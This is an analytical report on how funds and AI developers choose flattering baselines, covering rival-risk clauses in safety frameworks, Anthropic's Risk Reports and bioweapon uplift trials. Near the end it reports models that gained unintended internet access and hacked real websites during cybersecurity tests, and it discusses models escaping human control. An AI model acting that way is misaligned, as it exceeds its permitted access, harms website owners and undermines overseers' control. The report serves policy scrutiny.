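In principle, a fund should declare an index that resembles what it buys. Sensoy (2009), in *Performance evaluation and self-designated benchmark indexes in the mutual fund industry*, checked whether funds do. Sensoy counted a declared index as mismatched if it differed from the fund in the size of the companies or in whether they were cheap or fast-growing, and if an index of the fund's own type tracked its returns more closely. Between 1994 and 2004, 31.2% of funds had a mismatched index. On average, the declared indexes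 explained 70.6% of the variation in these funds' returns, while the better-matched ones explained 82.6%.

Funds that beat their declared index attracted more new money, even after Sensoy controlled for measures that fitted the funds better, and the extra money didn't appear to be a rational response to skill. Sensoy concluded that the evidence is consistent with funds choosing an index to attract money, though the data aren't direct evidence of motive.

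Cremers, Fulkerson and Riley (2021), in *Benchmark Discrepancies and Mutual Fund Performance Evaluation*, compared what funds held instead of how their returns moved. They used a measure called active share:

active share = ½ × Σ |weight of share *i* in the fund − weight of share *i* in the index|

Active share is zero when the fund and the index hold the same shares in the same proportions, and 100% when they have none in common. A fund with half its money in company X and half in Y has an active share of 50% against an index split equally between Y and Z. For each fund, Cremers and colleagues found which of 21 common indexes gave the lowest active share, and treated that index as the best match. They then calculated the active share between the declared index and the best match, and counted the fund as mismatched only if the result was above 60%. This threshold excluded many trivial differences,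 such as when a fund declares the Russell 1000 but best matches the Russell 3000.

*How funds change benchmarks to flatter their performance* (Swedroe, 2022) summarises the published results for 1,745 funds from 1991 to 2015. The declared index differed from the best match in 65% of observations, and the difference passed the 60% test in 37% of those, so about 24% of all observations were mismatched. On average, the mismatched funds beat their declared index by 0.17 points a year but trailed their best match by 1.26 points.

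Both figures depend heavily on the sample. In a 2019 draft by Cremers and colleagues, which used a smaller sample, the same kind of funds beat their declared index by 0.66 points and trailed their best match by 0.84. The gap between the two indexes' returns still stayed close to 1.5 points, and it came mostly from risk. Compared with the declared index, the funds held more of the kinds of shares that have historically earned higher returns.

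Some of these mismatches have a fairly innocent explanation. The *Benchmark Discrepancies and Mutual Fund Performance Evaluation Internet Appendix* reports that the most common mismatch is a fund that declares the Russell 2000 Value but best matches the S&P 600 Value. Both indexes track small, cheap companies, but the Russell family is easier to beat. Swedroe reports that the Russell 2000 returned 9.5% a year between 1994 and 2021, against 11.1% for the S&P SmallCap 600, because traders trade ahead of expected changes to the Russell index. A small-company fund could therefore have chosen a widely used small-company index in good faith and still ended up with an easy benchmark. When the appendix limits the comparison to Russell indexes on both sides, the gap falls from 1.46 points a year to 0.89 and just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

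It is also unclear which funds are mismatched. In their 2019 draft, Cremers and colleagues applied Sensoy's method to their own sample and found that 23% of funds were mismatched, close to the 26% they found with their own method. But only about a fifth of the cases flagged by either method were flagged by both. An outsider can therefore say with some confidence that perhaps a quarter of funds use a poor index, but with much less confidence which ones do.

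### Do investors see through it?

A fund gains by declaring a poor index only if investors judge it against that index. Cremers and colleagues found that when the declared index overstated a fund's performance by 1 point, the fund attracted as much money as it would have if its actual performance had been 0.54 points better. Investors as a group therefore ignored slightly less than half of the overstatement.

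In the 2019 draft, investors ignored more of the overstatement when the mismatch between the declared index and the best match was larger, but they still responded to it when the two had no shares in common. The results were similar whether or not institutions such as pension funds held much of the fund, which is fairly strong evidence that sophisticated investors do not make the choice of index harmless.

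Many fund companies seem to print a comparison with a market index for investors but use a comparison with similar funds when they set bonuses. Evans, Gomez and colleagues found in *Peer Versus Pure Benchmarks in the Compensation of Mutual Fund Managers* that, for 71% of managers, pay depends on a comparison with similar funds rather than a market index. Those managers worked harder and earned higher returns before fees, and their employers tended to serve more sophisticated investors.

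### Replacing the index also replaces the past

A fund that declares an easy index in advance takes a risk, because nobody knows which index will do badly over the next ten years. A fund that changes its index later can avoid this risk by picking one that did badly over the past ten. In *Moving the Goalposts?*, Mullally and Rossi (2025) studied funds that change their index when past returns are already known, using changes they collected by hand from prospectuses.

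American funds report their average returns over the past one, five and ten years next to those of the index. When a fund adopts a new index, it may compare its old returns with the new index's old returns, including years when it was using a different one. It must keep showing the previous index for one year and can then drop it. Suppose a fund has earned 6.0% a year over ten years, its index has earned 6.5%, and it switches to one that earned 5.8%. To keep the example simple, assume these averages don't change in the following years:

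| Prospectus | Fund | Old index | New index | What the investor sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 6.0% | 6.5% | – | 0.5 points behind |
| First year after | 6.0% | 6.5% | 5.8% | Behind one index, ahead of the other |
| Later years | 6.0% | – | 5.8% | 0.2 points ahead |

The fund's relative score has improved by 0.7 points, all of it from the baseline effect, while the own effect is zero. The new comparison also covers all ten years, so the fund appears to have been ahead the whole time.

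In a 2022 post for CLS Blue Sky Blog, *How Mutual Funds Change Benchmarks to Manipulate Performance*, Mullally and Rossi report that 1,050 of 2,870 funds changed their index at least once between 2006 and 2018, averaging 2.27 changes each. The indexes they added had lower past returns than those already in use, by 0.83% over one year, 2.39% over five and 4.81% over ten. These appear to be cumulative returns, because the gap grows with the period. If so, the ten-year advantage is at most about half a percentage point a year, which is modest but could let a fund that slightly trails its old index beat the new one.

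The funds that did this tended to have poor past performance, be losing investors' money, charge high fees and sell through brokers, whose customers are usually less sophisticated. According to Swedroe's summary of an earlier draft, they were also more likely to practise "portfolio pumping", buying more of the shares a fund already owns just before a reporting period ends to push up their prices. This makes it less plausible that the index changes were routine.

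The changes seem to have helped funds attract money. Over the next five years, funds that changed their index attracted $70 million more than funds that kept theirs. Better performance doesn't explain the difference, because the funds that changed continued to underperform their peers. But funds decide when to change, so some of the money might have followed something else that happened at the same time, such as a new sales campaign.

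*Credit Where It's Not Due* describes a similar pattern in bond funds, which beat their declared indexes by 3% over three years but trail better-matched indexes. Bond funds also switched to easier indexes after doing badly, and investors then gave them more money for a while. Convention also explains some of the mismatch, since much of the industry uses the Bloomberg U.S. Aggregate index whether or not it suits the fund.

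### Cheating or competing?

A fund may have a good reason to change its index. If it moves from investing in large companies to small ones, an index of large companies is no longer very useful to investors as a benchmark. Investment Advisor (2022) asked the fund company Vanguard about Mullally and Rossi's study, and Vanguard replied that it follows a "multi-dimensional process" when choosing and changing indexes.

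Honest changes should bring the index closer to what the fund holds, and the earlier draft tested this. Of 766 indexes that funds added, 454 (59%) were of a type that wasn't the best match for the fund's strategy. In those cases the new index's ten-year return was 8.83 points lower than that of the best-matching type, which is difficult to explain as honest correction. The other 41% did match the fund's strategy, so a change of index doesn't by itself show that a fund is trying to make its results look better.

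Chen, Evans and Sun (2025), in *Self-Declared benchmarks and fund manager intent*, give a more favourable account of the industry. They found that funds with a mismatched index held 45% of assets in 2008 and 27% in 2020, mainly because specialised funds switched to an index that suited them. They credit several pressures, including investors who learned to look more closely, oversight by institutions and competition between funds. They also found that mismatches were less likely to flatter performance among funds whose strategies are hard to categorise. A fund that buys all kinds of companies has no perfect index, so a mismatch is weak evidence about its motives. The decline is smaller when measured by the number of funds instead of their assets. Alpha Architect's *Self-Declared Benchmarks and Fund Manager Intent* gives a fall from 34.2% to 27.2%, in a sample of 3,706 funds that made 662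 changes.

Two studies of overlapping years describe index changes in nearly opposite terms, and both could be right. Suppose a fund that buys cheap companies has always declared the S&P 500 as its benchmark, and cheap companies have done badly for ten years. Switching to an index of cheap companies would correct a mismatch and also lower the past returns the fund has to beat, so the manager has both an honest and a selfish reason to switch.

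The informative cases are those where the better-matched index has the higher past return, so switching to it would make the fund look worse. If funds correct their index just as often in those cases, competition is a good explanation for the falling number of mismatches. If they correct it only when it helps them, the fall partly results from opportunism. Mullally and Rossi's 59% figure suggests that opportunism explains a large share of changes, but it depends on the researchers' judgment of which type of index matches best.

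### Choosing when to compare

When companies set executives' pay, they face the related choice of whether to make a comparison at all. Under Holmström's theory, a company should filter the market's movements out of an executive's pay by judging the executive against other firms. Garvey and Milbourn (2006), in *Asymmetric Benchmarking in Compensation*, found that companies do this unevenly. Executives' pay rises more when good luck raises their company's value than it falls when bad luck lowers it. In effect, the comparison matters more in bad years, when it helps the executive.

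Luck that averages zero can still raise an executive's average pay if the company passes on more of the good luck than the bad. Suppose luck would change pay by a normally distributed amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1 million a year, and the company passes on all of the good luck but only two-thirds of the bad. The executive gains about $130,000 a year on average. The company may have a sensible reason, such as keeping an executive who might leave after a bad year. Even so, shareholders who believe they are paying for skill are partly paying for market movements the executive didn't cause.

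### How far the comparison with AI developers goes

AI developers also choose their own baselines, and often know the results before they choose. When Moonshot releases its next model, it can compare the model's hacking score with that of the filtered K3.1 Pro, the unfiltered version or a DeepSeek model. It already has scores for all three, so it knows which comparison would look best, just as a fund does when it looks back over ten years of index returns.

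Like fund managers, developers can change the baseline for past results. Suppose a developer has reported for two years that each of its models gives fewer harmful answers than the one before, but its third model gives more. It can switch the baseline to a rival's model for all three years, so that its chart shows a lead in every year and the third model's worse result is less noticeable. Mullally and Rossi propose that funds compare past returns only with the index declared at the time, and the same rule would prevent this switch. Some revisions of past results are useful, however. An evaluator who reruns the original baseline on a harder test also changes old numbers, but does so to keep the comparison fair. Revision becomes a problem when the developer substitutes a different baseline and stops showing the old one.

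The analogy is weakest on measurement. The S&P 500's return for 2015 is public and the same for everyone, so researchers could swap one index for another and recalculate the performance of thousands of funds. A model's harmful-answer rate depends on how hard the tester tries, and the tester is often a rival developer. That developer can create a weak baseline as well as pick one, whereas a fund can only pick a weak index. If the test is private, no outsider can redo the comparison with a better baseline.

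Finance has this problem to some extent, because companies that sell index funds sometimes design the indexes themselves and calculate what they would have earned in the past. *Smart Beta Mirage* examines "smart beta" indexes, which select shares by a rule that is supposed to beat the market. Before funds based on these indexes went on sale, the indexes beat the market by about 3% on paper. Afterwards they trailed it by 0.5% to 1%, and the study found strong evidence that the designers had searched past data for rules that happened to work. Designing an index this way resembles designing an AI test after seeing how one's own model behaves.

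Opportunistic baseline choices would also be harder to detect in AI than in finance, because there are far fewer developers than funds. Any one fund might have an honest reason for changing its benchmark, so Mullally and Rossi needed 2,870 funds over 13 years to show that the changes tended to go in one direction. Williams and colleagues counted only thirteen organisations with a safety framework, and each releases a handful of important models a year. Even if developers chose baselines as opportunistically as the worst funds do, a statistical study would take many years to detect it. The absence of such a study is therefore weak evidence that developers behave better.

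A fund's return measures what its investors want, which is money, and an investor who was misled by a benchmark can still see later how much the fund made. A chatbot's score on a safety test is only a rough guide to the harm it does. If a developer's choice of baseline makes a dangerous model look safe, its users get no regular report showing how much it harmed them.

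## Should a developer get credit because rival models are riskier?

Some safety frameworks allow an AI developer to protect its own models less if a rival is careless. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the thirteen frameworks they counted refer to rivals' models, explicitly or implicitly. The six belong to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

Suppose a developer runs an expensive filter, and its chatbot gives harmful answers to 2% of dangerous requests. A rival then releases an equally capable chatbot that gives harmful answers to 30%, which puts the first chatbot 28 points ahead. If the developer's framework lets it loosen its safeguards because of that lead, it might switch to a cheaper filter that raises its chatbot's rate to 20%. The chatbot would then give ten times as many harmful answers as before but still be 10 points ahead of its rival.

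### What the clauses allow

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, included a very narrow clause of this kind. The company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with government authorities. A much broader clause in October 2024 let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that doing so would add only a "small" amount of risk. In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including its own, and to press the US government to regulate.

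This clause was in a footnote. The executive summary of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that "will keep risks below acceptable levels". Anyone who read only the summary would have thought the limit was absolute.

As they stood in October 2025, the other five frameworks used rivals' models in different ways:

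| Developer | Baseline | What the comparison can change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Another developer's highly capable model without comparable safeguards | The safeguards that OpenAI requires |
| Google DeepMind | Public models with similar capabilities and weaker security | The recommended level of security |
| Meta | A world without this particular model | Whether the model counts as a critical risk at all |
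| Microsoft | Available tools and information, including open-weight models | The capability level that Microsoft assigns to the model |
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools, which might include other models | Whether the model reaches a threshold |

OpenAI set the most detailed conditions. Before adjusting its safeguards, it must "rigorously confirm" that the other model exists and lacks comparable safeguards. The adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must announce it publicly. OpenAI must also stay more protective than the other developer and share information to prove it.

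The requirement to stay ahead does some good because it prevents two developers from repeatedly undercutting each other. Suppose OpenAI blocks 98% of dangerous requests and a rival blocks 70%. If OpenAI dropped to 71%, the rival couldn't use that to justify going lower, because OpenAI would still be stricter. But the requirement doesn't prevent a whole industry from settling just above its least careful member, and if that member falls to 50%, the others can follow. Whether they did would depend on how strictly they applied the other condition, that overall risk must not meaningfully increase.

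Meta's rule has a different weakness. A model reaches Meta's critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two developers each release a model that could guide an amateur through building a weapon, an attacker who lost access to one could use the other. Neither model then meets the threshold, although withdrawing both would prevent the attack. The rule also rewards whoever releases second, because only the first model meets the threshold when it is released.

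Lawyers know this as a problem with "but-for" causation, which asks whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker who has worked at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mine owner can truthfully point out that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some jurisdictions hold every owner liable regardless. Williams and colleagues suggest that AI developers could face similar claims, particularly if they first recognise a risk, put safeguards in place and then weaken them because of a competitor. (They also find it unclear how Meta applies its test in practice, so it may be stricter than the wording suggests.)

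### The case for looking at rivals

Marginal risk became prominent in AI partly through a debate about open-weight models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues asked how much these models added to existing dangers, such as those from information already on the internet. They found too little research to answer this for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons. The question was a useful correction, because a model's ability to repeat a hazardous fact is weak evidence of added risk if a search engine can find the same fact. But search engines existed before the AI industry, and rival models are that industry's own products. Developers who count each other's models as part of the baseline are using risk their industry created to excuse new risk.

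The argument for a rival baseline is strongest for security against theft. If anyone can download a model at least as capable, a thief gains little by stealing a developer's weights (the files that make up a model). Google DeepMind gives this as a reason it might adjust its security levels. The comparison is also unusually easy to check, since any developer can run an open-weight model on its own computers and test it for as long as it likes.

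The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act, appears to allow this reasoning. According to Williams and colleagues, its Commitment 6 seems to permit comparison with rivals' open models for security, but it is less clear whether this extends to other safeguards. The Code also lightens some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, provided the reference model's own risks are acceptable. A developer therefore doesn't get this relief just for being safer than a dangerous model.

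A broader argument is that one developer's restraint removes little of the total risk. If ten developers contribute equally to a risk, each can remove at most a tenth of it, and less if dangerous users move to the other nine. Safeguards take money and time, so a developer may reasonably ask why it should pay for protection that barely changes the outcome. But all ten can make this argument, and if they all act on it, the whole risk remains.

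Anthropic makes a stronger claim, that restraint could increase total risk. If a careful developer paused while others continued, it might lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy, and the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This argument about pausing doesn't easily extend to safeguards in general. A developer can run an expensive filter against weapons requests and still compete at the frontier. The claim also depends on how much good the developer does by staying at the frontier, and so far the developer itself has made that estimate.

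### What a developer would have to know

Williams and colleagues break the decision to lower safeguards into three steps. The developer would have to establish that another model has passed a capability threshold, that the other model's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own wouldn't meaningfully increase total risk. They found no framework that explained how a developer would do this.

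Developers struggle with the first step even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter protections, it hadn't yet determined whether the model needed them. In a later post, Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing isn't strong evidence that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such trials finish.

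A developer usually knows much less about a rival's model than about its own. It can rely on the rival's announcements, but these may exaggerate what the model can do or report tests that aren't comparable. An inflated marketing claim could give another company a reason to lower its safeguards. Developers sometimes evaluate each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, and more of this would help.

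The second step is hard because outsiders can't see many safeguards. A company may keep them secret for security reasons, and two companies may reach the same level of protection by different methods. Testing the rival's model directly helps only if the developer attacks it no harder than it attacks its own.

Errors at these two steps don't cancel out. A developer that wrongly judges a rival to be safe keeps its own safeguards as they are, but it may lower them if it wrongly judges even one rival to be dangerous. Suppose a developer assesses twelve rivals, all as careful as it is, and has a 5% chance of wrongly judging each one to be riskier. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

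### When total risk stays the same

The third step would be difficult even with perfect information about rivals. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues write that lowering one developer's safeguards would leave total risk unchanged only if attackers know about the riskier model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together.

The following example shows how much depends on the first two. Five equally capable chatbots each receive 1,000 dangerous requests. Four of them block 99%, 98%, 97% and 95% of these requests, and the fifth blocks only 60%. The four stricter developers then all cut their protection to 61%, just above the weakest. The table gives the number of requests that succeed:

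| Attackers who already use the weakest chatbot | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| None, beyond its original users | 510 | 1,960 |
| 80% of all attackers | 1,702 | 1,992 |
| All attackers | 2,000 | 2,000 |

(In the middle row, the other 20% of attackers are spread evenly over the five chatbots.)

If every attacker has already found the weakest chatbot, the other four developers' safeguards achieve nothing, so cutting them does no harm. If no attacker has switched, cutting them nearly quadruples the number of successful attacks. In the middle case, the number rises by 17%, although the strictest developer's cut alone would have raised it by only 4.5%. Each of the four could therefore describe its own contribution as small.

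Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable. Some attackers won't realise that a more helpful model exists, or will keep using the famous one they already know. Switching is probably easy in most cases, but moving from a commercial chatbot to an open-weight model can require computing power and technical skill. Williams and colleagues think the third condition is unlikely to hold, because models have different strengths and an attacker can combine them. In that case, a rival's model makes a developer's own safeguards more valuable, because they stop the attacker from using both models together.

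A rival's bad record is almost no excuse when the harm is accidental. Suppose a small rival has 10 million users, a larger developer has 100 million, and everyone has one conversation a day. The rival's chatbot gives dangerous health advice in one conversation in 10,000, and the larger developer's in one in 100,000, so each causes 1,000 dangerous conversations a day. If the larger developer lowers its safeguards to the rival's level, the total rises from 2,000 to 11,000. Its users weren't going to switch to the riskier chatbot to get bad advice, so its safeguards were protecting people the rival's chatbot would never have affected.

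Similarly, if one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, a second independent model with the same chance raises the chance of at least one escape to 1.99%. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped models might interact, for example by exchanging code, so the danger could more than double.

Williams and colleagues point out that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. The analogy works well for accidents, since one airline's failures don't protect another's passengers, but less well for the theft of a model that has a free equivalent, because the thief could use the free model instead.

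Small permitted increases in risk can add up even if each decision is correct, as happens when the baseline moves with each release. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that if developers shift towards a post-AI baseline, every new model can look incrementally safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. It recommends that developers state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high. The second recommendation matters because the combined risk can reach that level without any single developer breaking a rule, so someone has to monitor it.

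Open-weight releases make this worse. If a developer repairs a weak filter on a commercial chatbot, competitors can no longer point to it, but a downloadable model stays in the baseline permanently. Meta, whose models other companies may use as a baseline, also weighs benefits when it decides how to release a model below its critical threshold. Williams and colleagues note that this could lead Meta to accept weaker safeguards, which could trigger the clauses in other companies' frameworks. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* advises against relying on comparisons with earlier releases. For open-weight models, that advice therefore seems right for rivals' releases as well, at least where the model could cause a catastrophe.

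### Anthropic's new version

Anthropic dropped its clause in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy as version 3. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, Anthropic will maintain its existing filters, access controls and security against people with basic technical training who want to make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic once planned to require itself to protect more capable models against theft by powerful states. The policy now lists this protection among its industry recommendations, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

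The policy also includes commitments that depend on competitors, some of which require Anthropic to do more when a rival is safer. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every rival with a highly capable model can make a strong case for its safety, it will match or exceed their protection, and delay its own development until it can. If it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed to show that catastrophic risk is contained. If a single competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay.

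In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary, Williams and Freund observe that the change reverses Anthropic's default. Anthropic used to plan for strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors didn't have similar ones. It now plans for weaker safeguards and will adopt stronger ones if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead.

The reversal matters most when nobody knows much about rivals, which is the usual situation. Under the old clause, Anthropic had to establish that a rival was dangerous before it could lower its safeguards, so they stayed high when it lacked information. The first of these new commitments applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about all its relevant rivals, and without that evidence it is left with the weaker plan. One secretive competitor could keep the evidence from being strong. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell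 whether these scenarios apply, and says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

In exchange, Anthropic has made it harder for itself to use rivals' risks as a justification without disclosing it. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and state the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the risk from other developers. If it judges the industry-wide risk from systems like its own to be high, and cites marginal risk as part of its reason for going ahead, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to inform the public and encourage regulation.

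If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. The extra approval is a real obstacle, but Anthropic decides whether the risk is "high" and whether the comparison played a "major role". Outside review is required only when a report covers models that can automate AI research and contains significant redactions, or when the Trust asks for it.

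Williams and Freund first viewed version 3 negatively but came to see it more positively. They worry that dropping the implied promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. They also think that, by its own reasoning, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they point out that its old clause made every commitment conditional anyway. Keeping the clause would also have given the company a reason to claim that its marginal risk was small when it wasn't.

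Williams and Freund reasonably conclude that openness is better than an unreliable promise, but the old promise had some value even if Anthropic might have broken it. Breaking it would have drawn public attention, and Williams and Freund doubt that a report admitting to unacceptable risk would cause the same reaction. The new approach depends on people reading long reports and objecting to what they find.

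### What the Risk Reports state

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) measures marginal risk against other developers' systems. It defines absolute risk as the risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had models and practices similar to Anthropic's. This differs from both the total risk of Anthropic's own systems and the risk the industry actually poses.

Suppose five developers exist, Anthropic's systems have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and each of the other four developers' systems has a 1% chance. If one simply adds these small chances together, the different measures come out as follows:

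| Measure | Risk |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own systems | 0.1% |
| Anthropic's "absolute" risk (five developers like Anthropic) | 0.5% |
| The real industry | 4.1% |

The middle figure is sensible to report because a rival's carelessness can't improve it. It shows whether the developer's conduct would be acceptable if everyone behaved that way, which Meta's test doesn't address. But it leaves out how dangerous the real industry is, so a reader needs the last figure as well.

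In February, Anthropic rated the risks from sabotage by its models and from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", the risk from automated research as "very low", and the risk from new types of chemical and biological weapons as "low" with substantial uncertainty. For the known types, it explained that the same rating applied to both marginal and absolute risk. If the risk would be very low even with every developer acting like Anthropic, then Anthropic alone can add little. The choice between the two measures matters when absolute risk is higher, because only then can they differ substantially.

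The one exception is acceleration, which Anthropic discusses. Other developers may build powerful models sooner because they train on the outputs of Anthropic's models, learn from its methods or attract investment after it shows that AI is profitable. Suppose that this raises the rivals' combined risk in the example above from 4.0% to 4.3%. Anthropic would then have added 0.4 percentage points to the total risk, four times the risk from its own systems. A marginal-risk figure that treats the rivals' risk as fixed would miss three-quarters of that increase. Worse, Anthropic would look safer by comparison because it had helped raise the baseline risk.

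Anthropic calls acceleration a meaningful caveat to its low ratings. It adds that faster progress might also reduce risk, for example by preserving democracies' lead over authoritarian states, and that the net effect isn't obvious. If so, the company can't know whether acceleration, which could be its largest effect on total risk, raises or lowers that risk.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the report doesn't adequately support its risk rating of "very low". METR, an evaluation organisation, released two versions of the review in May, one covering the report as first received and an updated one that took account of expected changes. The conclusion doesn't show that the risk was high, but it does show why an absolute rating needs outside checking, even though comparison with a riskier rival model can't improve it.

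Anthropic's next report, published on 14 August, raised some of the ratings. Anthropic later explained, in the system card released with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, that it now considered the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low instead of very low because it was less certain after incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times in one evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found this only in a review prompted by events at OpenAI, whose own failures had led to a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face.

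A purely relative score could have hidden the problem, because OpenAI's failures might have made Anthropic look better by comparison. thezvi approves of the August report covering marginal risk as well as absolute risk, but notes that words such as "low" and "very low" have no strict definition. Readers therefore can't tell from the ratings how large the increase was.

According to thezvi, the August report also raised Anthropic's rating of the biological risk in February from "very low" to "low", and it rates the current risk as low but not negligible. The same report disclosed that biological filters had been off for traffic from a contractor. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* puts the duration at eleven months. The revised rating makes Anthropic's earlier result look worse, not better, but it still affects the comparison. Readers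 who see only the new ratings will find little change since February, and they would have to check the old report to see that Anthropic had been too confident.

### Has anyone used a clause?

Neither GovAI publication names a developer that has lowered its safeguards because a rival's were weaker, and Williams and Freund state that version 3 left Anthropic's existing safeguards in place. Anthropic's new approval rule probably hasn't applied yet, because it takes effect when the company considers industry-wide risk from systems like its own to be high, and both Risk Reports rate the risks as low or very low.

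This is fairly weak evidence that rivals' models make no difference. OpenAI promised to announce any adjustment under its clause, so the public should learn if it makes one. Under their frameworks, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon make the comparison when they first decide how dangerous a model is. If a rival's model leads one of them to assign a lower rating, the new model never receives the stricter safeguards, so the company has no need to lower them later.

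Anthropic's history shows that competition can also weaken protection without anyone using a clause. Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because it expected that rivals might not match its most demanding safeguards, and it stopped promising to adopt some of them on its own. A check for removed safeguards would miss this change, because Anthropic hadn't yet put those safeguards in place.

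## How can AI's effect be measured when there is no longer a world without AI?

A developer can keep rival models out of the comparison by measuring how much its own model helps people who would otherwise have no AI. The usual method is an uplift trial, in which researchers randomly assign participants to a group with the model or a comparison group without it, give both groups the same task, and report the difference or ratio between their results. Random assignment should make the groups about equally skilled and motivated at the start, so a large gap at the end is good evidence that the model caused it.

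Comparing against a baseline works only if the comparison group doesn't use AI. That was easy to arrange a few years ago. Today search engines put AI-written answers above their results, and some professionals refuse to work without AI even when researchers offer to pay them.

### Trials on biological tasks

AI developers worry that a model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. An uplift trial is the most direct way to test this, but few developers have run one. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven developers in July 2025 and listed a trial for only one, Anthropic.

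Anthropic described its trial in Claude Opus 4's system card, the document that reports a model's test results on release. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The comparison group had the internet, and the other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a rubric.

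| Group | Average score | Ratio to the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic considered a ratio of up to 2.8 acceptable and a ratio of 5 or more a significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic thought it was too close to that threshold to rule out the need for stricter protections. That caution seems right, because a ratio from such small groups is very uncertain. Even if the ±13% describes only the spread among participants, and each group had nine people, the 95% range for the ratio is about 1.7 to 3.6. Every participant also made critical errors, so the 63% is not a probability of success.

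Novices gained more on a broader set of computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 biology novices problems from eight tests, some of which took up to 13 hours. Access to several models from 2025 raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. On three of the four tests with scores from human experts, novices with AI beat experts without it. The design was looser than a standard trial because ten participants, who took six of the eight tests, alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds, worked only with AI or only without it.

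Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but the interval they give for that figure is for an odds ratio. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an odds ratio is further from 1 than the plain ratio of success rates, which here is about 3.4. If one treats Anthropic's rubric scores as success rates, the odds ratio in its Opus 4 trial is (0.63 / 0.37) / (0.25 / 0.75), or 5.1. Zhang and colleagues therefore found a larger effect than Anthropic by the plain ratio (3.4 against 2.5) but a smaller one by the odds ratio (4.2 against 5.1).

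The effect was much smaller in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt five tasks that model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

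That result is weak evidence that the models were useless. The trial's planners had assumed that 18.8% of the comparison group would succeed, nearly three times the actual figure. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

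Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes an earlier pilot with the opposite problem, a 2024 laboratory trial with eight people that found no uplift. The protocols were fairly basic, and the internet-only participants did surprisingly well, so the model had little room to help.

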